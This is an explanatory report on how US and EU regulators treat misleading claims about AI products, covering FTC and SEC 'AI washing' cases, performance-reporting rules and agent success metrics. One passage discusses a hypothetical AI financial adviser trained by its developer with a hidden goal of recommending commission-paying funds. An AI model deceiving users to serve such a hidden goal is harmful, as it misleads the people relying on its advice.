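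The FTC (2025) finalised its order against DoNotPay in January 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. It now needs competent and reliable evidence before claiming that a product performs as well as a human professional. The order covers every profession, so the company would need the same kind of evidence to advertise a "robot accountant". Here, too, the agency declined to require audits.

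In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson supported the case against DoNotPay but stressed that it applied the same standard of honesty as in any other industry. He doubted that the public would benefit from suppressing a program that gave accurate legal advice, or one that offered less but was honestly described. On this approach, DoNotPay could have legally sold the same letter generator as a set of templates.

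### Puffery and testable claims

US law allows puffery, which is exaggeration so obvious that ordinary consumers do not take it seriously. A slogan such as "the future of investing" is puffery because no test could prove it wrong. DoNotPay might have argued that "robot lawyer" is also puffery because nobody takes it literally. But a resolution rate of 76% and a promise to draft a valid contract are factual claims.

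Grand language can lose this protection when it appears beside specific claims. The FTC gives the example of a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle". The seller called the phrase puffery, but the agency concluded that the phrase would, alongside the seller's other exaggerated claims, make consumers more likely to believe that the antenna was better than others. "Robot lawyer" had much the same effect, since DoNotPay surrounded it with lists of legal tasks.

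The promise that Fin will resolve "every customer issue, no matter how complex" is harder to judge. A business buyer would probably not take it literally, given the average on the same page, but might still reasonably conclude that Fin can handle complex queries about as well as simple ones, which the seller could test.

Calling a claim an opinion does not always protect the seller. The FTC can act against an opinion if the seller does not honestly hold it, or if consumers would reasonably take it as a statement of fact. AltIndex's phrase "a strong likelihood of beating the market" sounds like a judgement, but because it follows a table of returns, it gives readers the impression that someone has calculated the odds.

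### An implied promise of accuracy

In a draft policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy, the FTC proposed on 1 July 2026 to find an implied claim in the marketing of AI systems generally. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the agency cites AI companies' own advertising to argue that they have promised the best and most reliable answers their technology and resources allow. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal would break this promise and so deceive its users.

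An AI system's ordinary mistakes would not count as deception. According to DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, a company could still be liable for misstating how often its system makes errors. Texas had already raised this issue over the hallucination rates advertised by Pieces Technologies. A company could also be liable if the errors resulted from a decision to put another goal ahead of what users reasonably expect. Disclosure would be a defence only if it was prominent enough to change those expectations, which a sentence in the terms of service would not be.

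The FTC's main concern is political. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) quotes the agency's example of a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices". The agency also names Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which its press release says "appears to coerce companies into altering the output" of their models. It argues that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with Section 5.

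The evidence for the implied promise is thin. The FTC relies on a figure for how often consumers accept AI answers without checking them, which Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports as more than 90% of the time. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* traces the figure to a *Forbes* column that cited research by Anthropic. Even if the figure is right, it does not show what consumers think the seller promised, because they may skip checking when the question is trivial or checking is tedious. Much of the marketing language in question may also be puffery, which does not count as a promise.

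Critics object more fundamentally to the proposal's idea of accuracy. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), by those two groups and EFF, argues that there is no unaltered version of an AI system for a developer to depart from. Developers choose every system's training data and decide which answers to reward. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the assumption that correcting a system's bias makes it less accurate. For instance, a lending model that underrates some group of reliable borrowers would become more accurate if its developer fixed the error.

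The other main objection is constitutional. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Keith Fentonmiller argues in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that steering a model's answers is a form of editing, which the First Amendment protects. He recalls that in 2004 the FTC refused to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have required the agency to evaluate the news itself. He adds that the FTC's proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer, and contrasts it with the cases against DoNotPay and Workado, which he supports.

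Everyone would agree that some hidden goals deceive users. Suppose someone asks an AI financial adviser for the cheapest index fund, and the developer has trained it to name a fund that pays the developer a commission. The FTC could identify the cheapest fund from a price list, without judging anyone's politics. The FTC's 1983 letter also supports the idea that a seller implies a product is fit for its purpose, and can deceive by leaving out what buyers need to know. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argues more broadly in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI is a matter of consumer protection because people now rely on it for financial and legal guidance.

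This reply justifies action against secret commissions better than the whole proposal. The FTC could bring the index-fund case under its existing test by showing what the developer's advertisements led its customers to expect. For disputed questions of history or politics, the agency would have to decide which answer was correct before calling another a distortion. It did not have this problem with Workado, which had published a number that anyone could compare with test results.

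The comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and the statement was still a proposal when DiResta wrote about it on 19 August. By adopting it, the FTC would announce how it interprets Section 5 but would not create a new binding rule. The agency would still have to prove in each case that a company had misled reasonable consumers about something material.

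## Claims that AI does the work

Workado's 98.3% was a claim about results, which the company could have supported with a suitable test. Sellers also make claims about method, for example that AI picks the stocks or completes the purchase. These claims can be false even when the results are good. The SEC brought an early case in 2012 against twin brothers who sold a "stock picking robot".

### The stock-picking robot

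Alexander and Thomas Hunter were 16 and living in Britain when they started their business in 2007. They sold a newsletter for $47 a year and told subscribers that its picks came from Marl, a program that found penny stocks (very cheap shares, usually in small companies) that were about to rise. According to SEC Actions' *First There Was Siri Now There Is Marl*, they claimed on their website that Marl made 1,986,832 calculations a second and that one of its designers had developed a famous trading model for Goldman Sachs. They also claimed that investors who followed it could earn 34% a week, which would turn $100 into about $400 million in a year.

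According to the SEC (2012), Marl did not pick any stocks. On another website, the Hunters offered to promote shares for a fee, and they filled the newsletter with shares that promoters had paid them to recommend. They received at least $1.2 million from subscribers and $1.865 million from promoters. For another $97, subscribers could download a home version of the robot. When Alexander Hunter asked freelance programmers to bid on writing it, he said the software should "not actually find stocks at all". It would fetch the names he had put in a database, and it needed only to "appear advanced to the user".

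Many of the picks rose at first because subscribers rushed to buy when the newsletter went out near the start of the trading day, but the prices then collapsed. SEC Actions reports temporary gains of between 10% and 300% for 13 of the shares. A track record that measured each pick at its peak would have looked impressive, but the claim that a robot chose the shares would still have been false.

The SEC sued under general securities fraud laws, which cover publishers as well as advisers. The brothers settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Alexander agreed to pay a $100,000 penalty and Thomas $75,000, according to the SEC's *British Twin Brothers Agree to Pay $175,000* (2013).

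### Delphia, Global Predictions and Rimar

In March 2024 the SEC announced its first settlements with investment advisers over AI washing. One was with Delphia, a Toronto firm that ran a robo-adviser for small savers. Financial Planning's *Beware, boasters* reports that the service had 29,000 accounts holding $7 million, or about $240 each. Delphia said it fed its clients' data, which could include their social media and card purchases, into an AI that could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC (2024) found that the firm did not have this capability, and Delphia agreed to pay $225,000.

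Delphia had tried to build the system and had collected some client data, but it never used the data to choose investments. It admitted this to SEC examiners in July 2021 and corrected its official brochure the next month. But it kept telling clients until August 2023 that their data powered its algorithm, according to Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over "AI-Washing"* (2024). The SEC blamed the firm's process for approving advertisements, in which employees and consultants did not know who was responsible for what.

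Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm, advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts" and called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found both claims false, and the firm agreed to pay $175,000. Mayer Brown explains that the firm's chatbot passed recommendations on to clients but did not generate them. The firm also said that its models were "outperforming IMF forecasts by 34%". According to Davis Polk's *Investment Management Funds Regulatory Update March 2024* (2024), the firm did not explain what the 34% measured and had kept no records to support it.

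Origin now makes much the same claim. The claim may be true of Origin, but Origin would need a reasonable basis for believing that it could produce documents to support it, which Global Predictions could not do for its own version.

The third firm, Rimar Capital, raised $3.725 million from 45 investors by claiming to have an AI-driven platform for trading shares and crypto assets. It had no such platform, and the programmers it boasted of worked for overseas companies it did not own, as Pedersen, Chandrasekhar and Moody report in *SEC Settles Charges for Defrauding Investors in "AI Washing" Scheme*. Rimar also misstated its investment returns and the amount of money it managed. Its owner, Itai Liptz, agreed to pay a $250,000 penalty and $213,611 in repaid gains and interest, according to the SEC (2024). He also accepted an industry bar, with the right to reapply after five years.

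Clifford Boro, a board member who had helped to raise the money, agreed to pay $60,000. The SEC charged him only with negligence, saying he would have known the statements were false if he had taken reasonable care. Directors therefore cannot safely repeat what a founder tells them about the company's AI.

### Nate and Presto

In two other cases, companies claimed to have automated a task that people were still doing. Nate sold a shopping app that was supposed to complete purchases on any retailer's website with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million from investors and told them that the app could "transact online without human intervention". The SEC (2025) alleges that contract workers, mainly in the Philippines, completed virtually all the purchases by hand.

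In February 2020 an investor's employee asked Saniger how often a person had to step in. He replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the most important sites. The employee had also tried the app and completed a purchase, but this didn't show that the automation worked, because Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations. He later gave the engineers a "VIP" list of potential investors whose orders they should complete promptly. In June 2021 an employee told him in a Slack message that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

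Later that year Nate began using bots, simple programs that work only on the websites they were set up for. Saniger had dismissed bots in his pitch to early investors because they "crash every time the merchant adds a new product". The company closed in January 2023, after a news article questioned its use of AI. Prosecutors have also charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), so the account above remains an allegation.

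Presto's product, Presto Voice, takes orders at drive-through restaurants. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, the company said the product was "eliminating human order taking". The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found that Presto's own version of the software only turned the customer's speech into text. Workers in countries including the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order. From June 2023 Presto tested an improved version, but people still entered about 70% of its orders.

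Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. These counted orders that the restaurant's own staff had not touched, even if people overseas had worked on them. One executive warned colleagues in January 2023 that the company was advertising this accuracy to investors while the AI was "doing NONE of the work". The figure may have been useful to a restaurant owner who wanted to free up staff. It misled investors because a company that needs a worker for each order has costs that rise with its sales.

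The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law but imposed no financial penalty, as The D&O Diary notes. Presto Voice stayed on the market. Mira (2025), in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*, reports that new owners bought the business and put $18 million into it.

### Cox Media Group's business customers

The SEC brought the Nate and Presto cases on behalf of investors, while the FTC's case against Cox Media Group concerned small businesses that had bought the product. From 2023 the company sold them a marketing service called Active Listening, which its website advertised with the words "It may seem like black magic, but it's not-it's AI." The service supposedly used AI to overhear conversations near phones and smart speakers and pick out people who wanted to buy something.

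The FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation* alleges that the service used no voice data and that Cox was reselling data brokers' email lists at a large markup. Cox had promised customers leads from their own area, but the lists covered the whole country. Some customers doubted the technology, and Cox coached its staff to reassure them by citing 570 data sources and naming Amazon, Google and Samsung. The buyers were businesses, but that gave them little protection because they could not inspect the system and Cox had prepared answers to their questions.

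Under the settlement, Cox must pay $880,000, and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, must each pay $25,000. All the money goes towards refunds for Cox's customers. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* dates the announcement of the final orders to 27 August 2026. The FTC charged the two smaller firms with supplying the sales pitches that Cox used to deceive its customers. That charge is compatible with Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case, which defended the developer of a general tool, because these firms had allegedly supplied the false claims themselves.

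### Why method claims are easier to disprove

Company records can quickly settle a claim about how work gets done, whereas luck can hide a stock-picker's lack of skill for years. If Nate had really automated 93% of its purchases, an investigator who picked three at random would have only about a 1 in 2,900 chance of finding that people had completed all three. The investigator could check the order log to see who or what completed each purchase, and would find hundreds of contractors on the payroll whose only job was to complete purchases.

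Code can be just as good evidence of whether a product does what its seller claims. The Hunters' home version contained no method for analysing shares, and Delphia had no algorithm that could take in its clients' data. Messages between employees can also show what a company's leaders knew, which matters for charges that require intent. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that Nate had a dashboard showing its automation rate, and that Saniger restricted access to it and told employees the figures were a trade secret.

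The seller holds all this evidence, however. A trial purchase could not expose Nate, because a person working quickly behind the scenes produces the same result as software. SEC examiners discovered Delphia's false statements during an inspection, but the agency does not routinely inspect shopping apps. A buyer who cares how the work is done would do better to ask for a random sample of logs than for a demonstration.

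Method claims are also harder to disprove when they are vague. "AI" has no settled definition, so a company that uses a simple statistical formula might defend the label. In InvestmentNews' *Another AI-washing case shows where SEC is headed* (2024), a lawyer describes the SEC's cases up to then as "black-and-white" and suggests that the agency could move into greyer areas. Nate's bots would have been a grey case if Saniger had promised only "automation". Claims that specify a task and who performs it, such as Presto's, are much less open to argument.

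### Were these ordinary frauds?

Many lawyers see little new in these cases. Davis Polk writes that the core issue in the Delphia and Global Predictions cases "could not be simpler", since an adviser may not say it uses an AI model when it does not. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) compares the AI cases with the SEC's action against Theranos, which claimed its own device could run a wide range of blood tests but processed most samples on other companies' machines. The truck maker Nikola released a video of a prototype that seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill.

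Removing the AI from each case is one way to test the objection. Most of the fraud remains in the Hunters' case, because they hid the promoters' payments, and in Rimar's, because the firm misstated its returns. The same is true of the SEC's case against Nathan Fuller. The SEC (2026) announced in May that Fuller had allegedly raised $12.3 million from about 150 investors by promising to trade crypto assets with "proprietary AI-based trading bots". According to Securities Docket's *SEC Alleges Crypto Asset Fraud Scheme Involving "Proprietary AI-Based Trading Bots"*, he also spent at least $6.2 million of the money on himself and sent investors fake account statements. In September 2026 the SEC described further schemes that used fake AI stock trading. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports that hundreds of small investors lost more than $15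 million.

The cases against Delphia and Nate depend much more on the AI claims, because the technology was the main thing on offer. Even there, regulators did not need a legal definition of AI. It was enough that Delphia did not use its clients' data and that Nate allegedly needed people to make its purchases. The objection is therefore right that regulators could act without new rules on AI, at least against plain falsehoods. But the AI claims may still have done harm, because investors may have bought Nate's shares believing that software could handle more orders at little extra cost.

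Courts have barely tested the legal theory, since most of these companies settled without admitting anything. In June 2026 Quinn Emanuel, a firm that defends companies against the SEC, called Saniger's case the first about AI disclosures to head for trial. A jury has already decided a closely similar case. Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports that California jurors convicted Japheth Dillman of deceiving investors by claiming that his company's automatic trading platform was running when it was not. His co-founder testified against him.

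More cases may follow. David Woodcock, the SEC's head of enforcement, said in October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*.

### Real AI that performs badly

The SEC's case against Delphia concerned what the company's technology did, and the agency did not have to show that clients had earned poor returns. Delphia's advertising would have been true if the company had fed clients' data into an algorithm, even if the algorithm then chose worse investments.

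A product can work well even if its seller makes false claims about how it works. A Presto executive wrote in 2022 that accuracy could reach "95% or more with humans", and a restaurant might reasonably prefer that to a fully automated system that gets more orders wrong. If Presto had removed the workers to make its claim true, its customers could have received worse service.

A company whose AI answers every customer query can truthfully advertise that AI does all the work, even if many of the answers are wrong. To judge the quality of the work, a buyer needs figures for results and a definition of what they count. Presto's 95% could have been the correct share of orders that restaurant staff did not handle, but it still misled investors.

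## How results must be calculated and defined

Like Presto, investment advisers can mislead people with a correct figure. An adviser can report many accurate returns for the same portfolio, depending on which fees it deducts, which dates it picks and which accounts it includes. The Marketing Rule limits all three choices, although it prescribes no formula for returns and does not define "performance".

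### Returns before and after fees

Under the SEC's rule, an adviser that advertises gross performance (the return before fees) must also show net performance (the return after all fees and expenses a client paid or would have paid for the advice). The net figure must be at least as prominent as the gross one, cover the same period and use the same method.

The gap between results before and after fees widens every year. If a portfolio grows by 10% a year before fees, $100 becomes $259 after ten years. An annual fee of 1.5 percentage points reduces the growth to 8.5% a year and the final sum to about $226, which cuts the gain by about a fifth.

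Clients may pay different fees, so the adviser also has to decide whose fees to deduct. It can use the fees it actually charged or a "model fee". A model fee must either produce a result no higher than the actual fees would, or equal the highest fee charged to the people the advertisement is meant for. Suppose the portfolio's early clients paid only half a percentage point. Their $100 would have grown to $248, but a new client's $100 would have grown to $226 at the current fee.

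The SEC originally said, in a footnote to its explanation of the rule, that an adviser in this position "must use a model fee". In January 2026 the agency's staff softened this view in SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (2026), a set of answers to advisers' questions. They now think that whether the $248 is misleading depends on the whole advertisement, including its disclosures, and that advisers may show the effect of the higher fee in other ways. However, a reader who skips the disclosure will overestimate the return.

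An earlier staff answer, from February 2024, shows why gross and net returns need the same method. Private funds often report an internal rate of return, an annual growth rate that accounts for when money goes in and comes out. Suppose a fund borrows $100 million to buy a company, collects the money from its investors a year later, and sells the company for $120 million a year after that. Ignoring interest and fees, the return is 9.5% a year measured from the purchase and 20% measured from the investors' payment. A fund that measured its gross return from the purchase and its net return from the payment could hide the effect of its fees, and the staff consider that a violation.

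### Which dates and which accounts

Advisers must show results for the past one, five and ten years with equal prominence, and these periods must end no earlier than the last calendar year-end. If a portfolio has not existed for one of these periods, the adviser must show results for its whole life instead. Private funds are exempt from these requirements. The requirement to show all three periods matters most after a lucky year. For example, a portfolio that lost 5% in each of four years and then gained 40% has a one-year return of 40% but a five-year return of 2.7% a year.

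AltIndex advertised a gain over six months. An adviser running a real portfolio on the same scores could show a six-month gain only alongside returns for the prescribed periods, unless the portfolio was six months old.

The rule also restricts which results an adviser can choose to advertise. "Related" portfolios have substantially similar policies, objectives and strategies to the service on sale. An adviser that advertises the results of one related portfolio must include the results of all of them, unless leaving some out neither makes the advertised results materially higher nor changes the prescribed periods. "Extracted" performance is the results of only some of a portfolio's investments, such as its technology shares. An adviser may advertise extracted performance if it also provides the whole portfolio's results or offers to provide them promptly.

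Calculating an extract's performance after fees is a practical problem because clients usually pay for the management of a whole portfolio, not for each investment in it. The SEC staff at first required a net figure for every extract, but dropped this requirement in March 2025, as Vedder's *SEC Provides Helpful Marketing Rule FAQ Guidance* explains. An adviser can now show an extract's performance before fees if it labels the figure as gross and shows the whole portfolio's gross and net performance at least as prominently, for a period that includes the one the extract covers.

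The SEC staff apply the same conditions to measures such as volatility and the Sharpe ratio, without deciding whether these count as performance. Total return and internal rate of return do not qualify for this treatment, whatever the adviser calls them. The staff's answers have no legal force, but advisers can see from them when the staff would not recommend enforcement action.

This approach would suit AI agents. A seller could advertise its agent's success rate for refund requests, provided the success rate for all requests appeared next to it.

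### Composites

Many investment firms also follow the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), a voluntary code maintained by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. Its main tool is the composite, the combined record of all accounts run to the same strategy. A firm that claims to comply must include every fee-paying account it has discretion over in at least one composite, and it cannot move accounts between composites just because of their results. Closed accounts must stay in the historical record so that a firm's past results don't improve when clients with poor returns leave.

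Composites also weight accounts by size. Suppose a manager has three accounts: one of $1 million that gained 30%, one of $4 million that gained 5%, and one of $5 million that lost 2%. The composite return is 4%. A simple average would give 11%, and reporting only the best account would give 30%.

Weighting makes a similar difference to an AI agent's average. If an agent resolves 90% of a shop's 100 queries and 60% of a bank's 100,000, its average across the two customers is 75%, but it has resolved only about 60% of all the queries. A buyer would want to know whether Fin's 76% average is calculated across customers or across queries, and whether it includes customers who tried the product and cancelled.

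A seller of AI agents could build a composite more easily than an investment firm can, since its logs usually record every customer's results. The difficult part is deciding which customers belong in the same composite. Two businesses may use the same agent but give it different instructions, documents and permissions, which can affect the results as much as the agent does. GIPS offers a rough solution, since it excludes an account from a composite if the client's restrictions prevent the manager from carrying out the strategy. A seller could likewise exclude customers who prevent the agent from doing the work, but it would have to set the criterion before seeing the results.

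### What counts as success for an AI agent

AI agents have no performance measure as settled as the return on an investment, which is generally understood as the percentage change in its value. An agent's "success rate" depends on how many attempts it gets, who judges the result and which tasks the seller counts.

The number of attempts alone can change a figure greatly. If an agent succeeds on 60% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, it has a 99.9% chance of solving a task at least once in eight tries (1 − 0.4⁸) but a 1.7% chance of solving it all eight times (0.6⁸). Researchers call these measures pass@8 and pass^8, which are easy to confuse in print.

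Real attempts are rarely independent, because some tasks are harder than others. At the other extreme, an agent might always solve 60% of its tasks and never solve the rest:

| | Independent attempts | Same tasks always succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on one attempt | 60% | 60% |
| Succeeds at least once in eight | 99.9% | 60% |
| Succeeds eight times out of eight | 1.7% | 60% |

Which agent a buyer should prefer depends on the job. For a programming task with an automatic test, the 99.9% may be a fair description, since the buyer can run the agent eight times and keep the version that passes. The comparison with fees is close here, because eight attempts cost about eight times as much as one. An agent that issues refunds gets only one attempt with each customer, so a business with many similar customers needs the single-attempt rate and some evidence of which tasks fail.

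Customer-service agents raise the problem of who judges the result. According to its documentation as of 2025, Intercom, which launched the agent Fin, counted a case as resolved if the customer confirmed that Fin's last answer had helped or left without asking for more help. Zendesk waited until a conversation had been inactive for 72 hours, then had a language model assess whether its agent had dealt with the request. Ada used a language model to check that its agent's answers were relevant, accurate and safe, and excluded conversations passed to a person.

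Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations. It passes 240 to human staff, 300 customers confirm that it helped, and 460 leave without saying whether it did. Intercom's definition counts the last two groups as resolved, which gives a resolution rate of 76%. If a quarter of the silent customers had given up, the agent helped 64.5% of customers. Counting only the confirmed cases gives 30%, which is surely too low, because satisfied customers seldom write back to say so.

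When a customer stops replying, a language model can catch some failures, such as an answer that ignored the question, but it cannot tell from the conversation whether a promised refund arrived. Intercom and Zendesk also charged for each resolution, so a generous definition of "resolution" could raise a customer's bill as well as the advertised resolution rate. Business buyers therefore have good reason to check the definition, and they can compare it with their own records of repeat calls.

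Sellers can be compared even if they don't all use the same definition. The Marketing Rule lets advisers choose how to calculate returns but requires them to show the figures that would reveal a flattering choice. For a customer-service agent, those figures might be the share of cases the customer confirmed were resolved, the share where the customer left without saying, and the share handed to staff, along with the number of customers who came back about the same problem within a week.

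### The hallucination rate in Texas

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, over an undefined performance measure. The company sold software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. According to Healthcare Dive, it advertised separate rates for "critical" and "severe" hallucinations (false or misleading statements that an AI system generates), each less than one in 100,000.

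The Texas Attorney General's office (2024) called the figures "likely inaccurate" when it announced the settlement. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed its rate was accurate. The settlement did not resolve this disagreement.

An outsider could not have worked out from Pieces's slogan what its claimed severe error rate of one in 100,000 meant. They would have needed to know which errors counted as severe, and Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces itself complained about the industry's lack of a system for classifying them. They would also have needed to know whether the rate applied to summaries or to individual statements. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate applied to summaries, up to 54 in 5.4 million could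 contain a severe error. If it applied to statements and each summary contained 20, there could be up to 1,080 severe errors.

Verifying rates this low also requires a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one summary in 100,000 has a severe error, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. A company could use software to compare the summaries with patients' records, but the result would then depend on how many errors the software misses.

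Under the settlement, Pieces must explain what any advertised metric means and how it calculated the metric, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024). The audit option seems weaker, because an auditor might confirm that Pieces had counted its "severe" hallucinations correctly while a hospital still would not know what "severe" covered.

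Pieces must also give customers documentation on the known risks and limits of its products. This must include whatever users need to "monitor for patterns of inaccuracy", according to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024). That may help a hospital more than better advertising would, since its own staff see the errors. Pieces paid no civil penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). The agreement lasts five years.

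### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

The European Union's AI Act will require a similar disclosure from providers of "high-risk" AI systems, whether or not they have done anything wrong. Under Article 15, they must state their systems' accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it a few days beforehand. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among the uses in the first group. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their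 design changes significantly afterwards.

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary customer-service agents or stock-scoring tools, so most of the sellers discussed so far would not have to declare anything. The Act does not specify a metric even for the systems it covers, and "accuracy" can be a poor one. If a clinic scans 1,000 moles and ten are cancerous, software that labels every mole harmless is 99% accurate but misses all ten cancers.

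Technical standards could settle which metrics suit which systems, but the standards bodies have missed two deadlines. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists one harmonised standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development.

The declaration will reach the businesses that use these systems, but not everyone who sees an advertisement. The Act still links the declaration to advertising, because it defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which includes what the provider says in "promotional or sales materials". A company that advertises a hiring tool for every kind of job would therefore struggle to justify declaring the tool's accuracy for office jobs alone. Workado's 98.3% claim had the same flaw, because the company advertised its product for more uses than the figure covered.

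### Does a record survive a new model?

An investment manager who changes firms often wants to keep advertising the old results. The Marketing Rule calls these results predecessor performance and sets four conditions for advertising them. The people primarily responsible for the results must manage accounts at the new firm. The old accounts must be similar enough to the new ones for the results to be informative. The new firm must include all accounts managed in a substantially similar way, with the same narrow exception as for related performance. It must also disclose prominently that the results were achieved at another firm.

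The record therefore follows the people who made it. This makes sense because buyers use a record as evidence of skill, and buying the right to use a manager's name does not give a firm the manager's skill.

In an AI product, the closest thing to the manager is the model, together with its instructions, data and tools. Sellers often replace the model without renaming the product. The predecessor conditions do not address this, because they apply only to results from when another adviser, or none, advised the account. An adviser that replaces its model is still the same adviser. Only the rule's general bans on misleading statements would stop it from advertising the old model's returns as if they belonged to the new one.

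A seller may switch to a worse model because it is cheaper, and a performance record that continues across the change then hides the decline. Sellers can argue for keeping one record because most updates are small, and losing the record with each one would give them a reason to delay improvements. Human managers also keep their records when they change their methods, but a manager who learns something remains largely the same person, whereas a new model may come from a different developer and respond differently to the same request.

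The AI Act's concept of a "substantial modification" is of limited help. It covers changes that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affect the system's compliance or alter its purpose. A planned switch to a different model may not count, even if it changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

It would be better to have sellers report a new version's results separately whenever the change could plausibly affect the advertised result. They should also mark the date of the change and keep the older results available. This takes little work for a busy customer-service agent. A random sample of 10,000 largely independent cases is enough to measure a 76% resolution rate to within about one percentage point, and Fin's seller counts two million resolutions a week.

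A stock-picking model is much harder to judge this way. A seller with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs almost eleven years of results to pass Benhamou and colleagues' test, and few companies will run the same model for that long. If the record restarts with each version, it may never be long enough to be convincing. If the versions share a record, it is evidence of the company's ability to choose and replace models. That may be useful, but most buyers will read the record as a claim about the current model. Some sellers will prefer to run the new model on old market data, which produces a ten-year record in an afternoon, but of returns that no client earned.

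## Selected and simulated results

A backtest is a simulation of how a trading strategy would have performed on past data. It costs almost nothing to run, so a seller can run hundreds and advertise only the best one. Selection, which means showing the best of many results without the rest, can make a worthless method look effective, whether the results are real or simulated.

### Ten correct predictions

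Suppose someone who knows nothing about a share writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that it will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week, the sender drops the 512 who received the wrong prediction and sends the rest a new one, split the same way. After ten weeks and 2,046 letters, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row. That person has good reason to be impressed, because a forecaster who guessed at random would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of that record.

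The recipient could detect the trick only by seeing other people's letters. Selection can also mislead buyers when nobody is cheating. If 1,024 honest newsletters each make ten random yes-or-no guesses, on average one will get all ten right, and it will have the most impressive record to advertise.

### The best of many worthless strategies

The same problem affects the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. Over one year, the Sharpe ratios of strategies with no skill spread around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A single such strategy will usually score between −1 and 1, but the best of 100 will average about 2.5.

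Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, estimate the expected best score of N worthless strategies as

σ × [0.423 × Z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the strategies' Sharpe ratios, and Z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For 100 strategies, the two Z values are 2.33 and 2.68, which gives 2.53σ. Over T years σ is about 1/√T, so luck matters less in a longer record:

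| Worthless strategies tested | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one year | Expected best, five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The best of 100 strategies would easily pass Benhamou and colleagues' test, which requires a Sharpe ratio of only 1.645 over one year. That test works for a strategy that someone chose before seeing its results.

To correct for selection, Bailey and López de Prado compare a record with the best score that luck would produce in the same number of attempts, instead of with zero. Their deflated Sharpe ratio is

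Φ[(S − S₀) × √(n − 1) ÷ √(1 − aS + (b − 1)S²/4)],

where S is the record's Sharpe ratio per period (per day, for daily returns), S₀ is the expected best score from luck, n is the number of returns, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The terms a and b measure how lopsided the returns are and how often extreme ones occur. They lower the score of a strategy that makes small, steady gains but occasionally crashes.

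A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over three years of normally distributed daily returns scores 99.5% when compared with a Sharpe ratio of zero. If it was the best of 100 independent attempts whose Sharpe ratios varied only by luck, the expected best Sharpe ratio is 1.46. Compared with that, the strategy's score drops to 53%, far below the usual standard of 95%.

To make this correction, a buyer needs to know the number of attempts, which usually only the seller knows. Even the seller may find them hard to count, because 100 small variations on one strategy amount to far fewer than 100 independent attempts.

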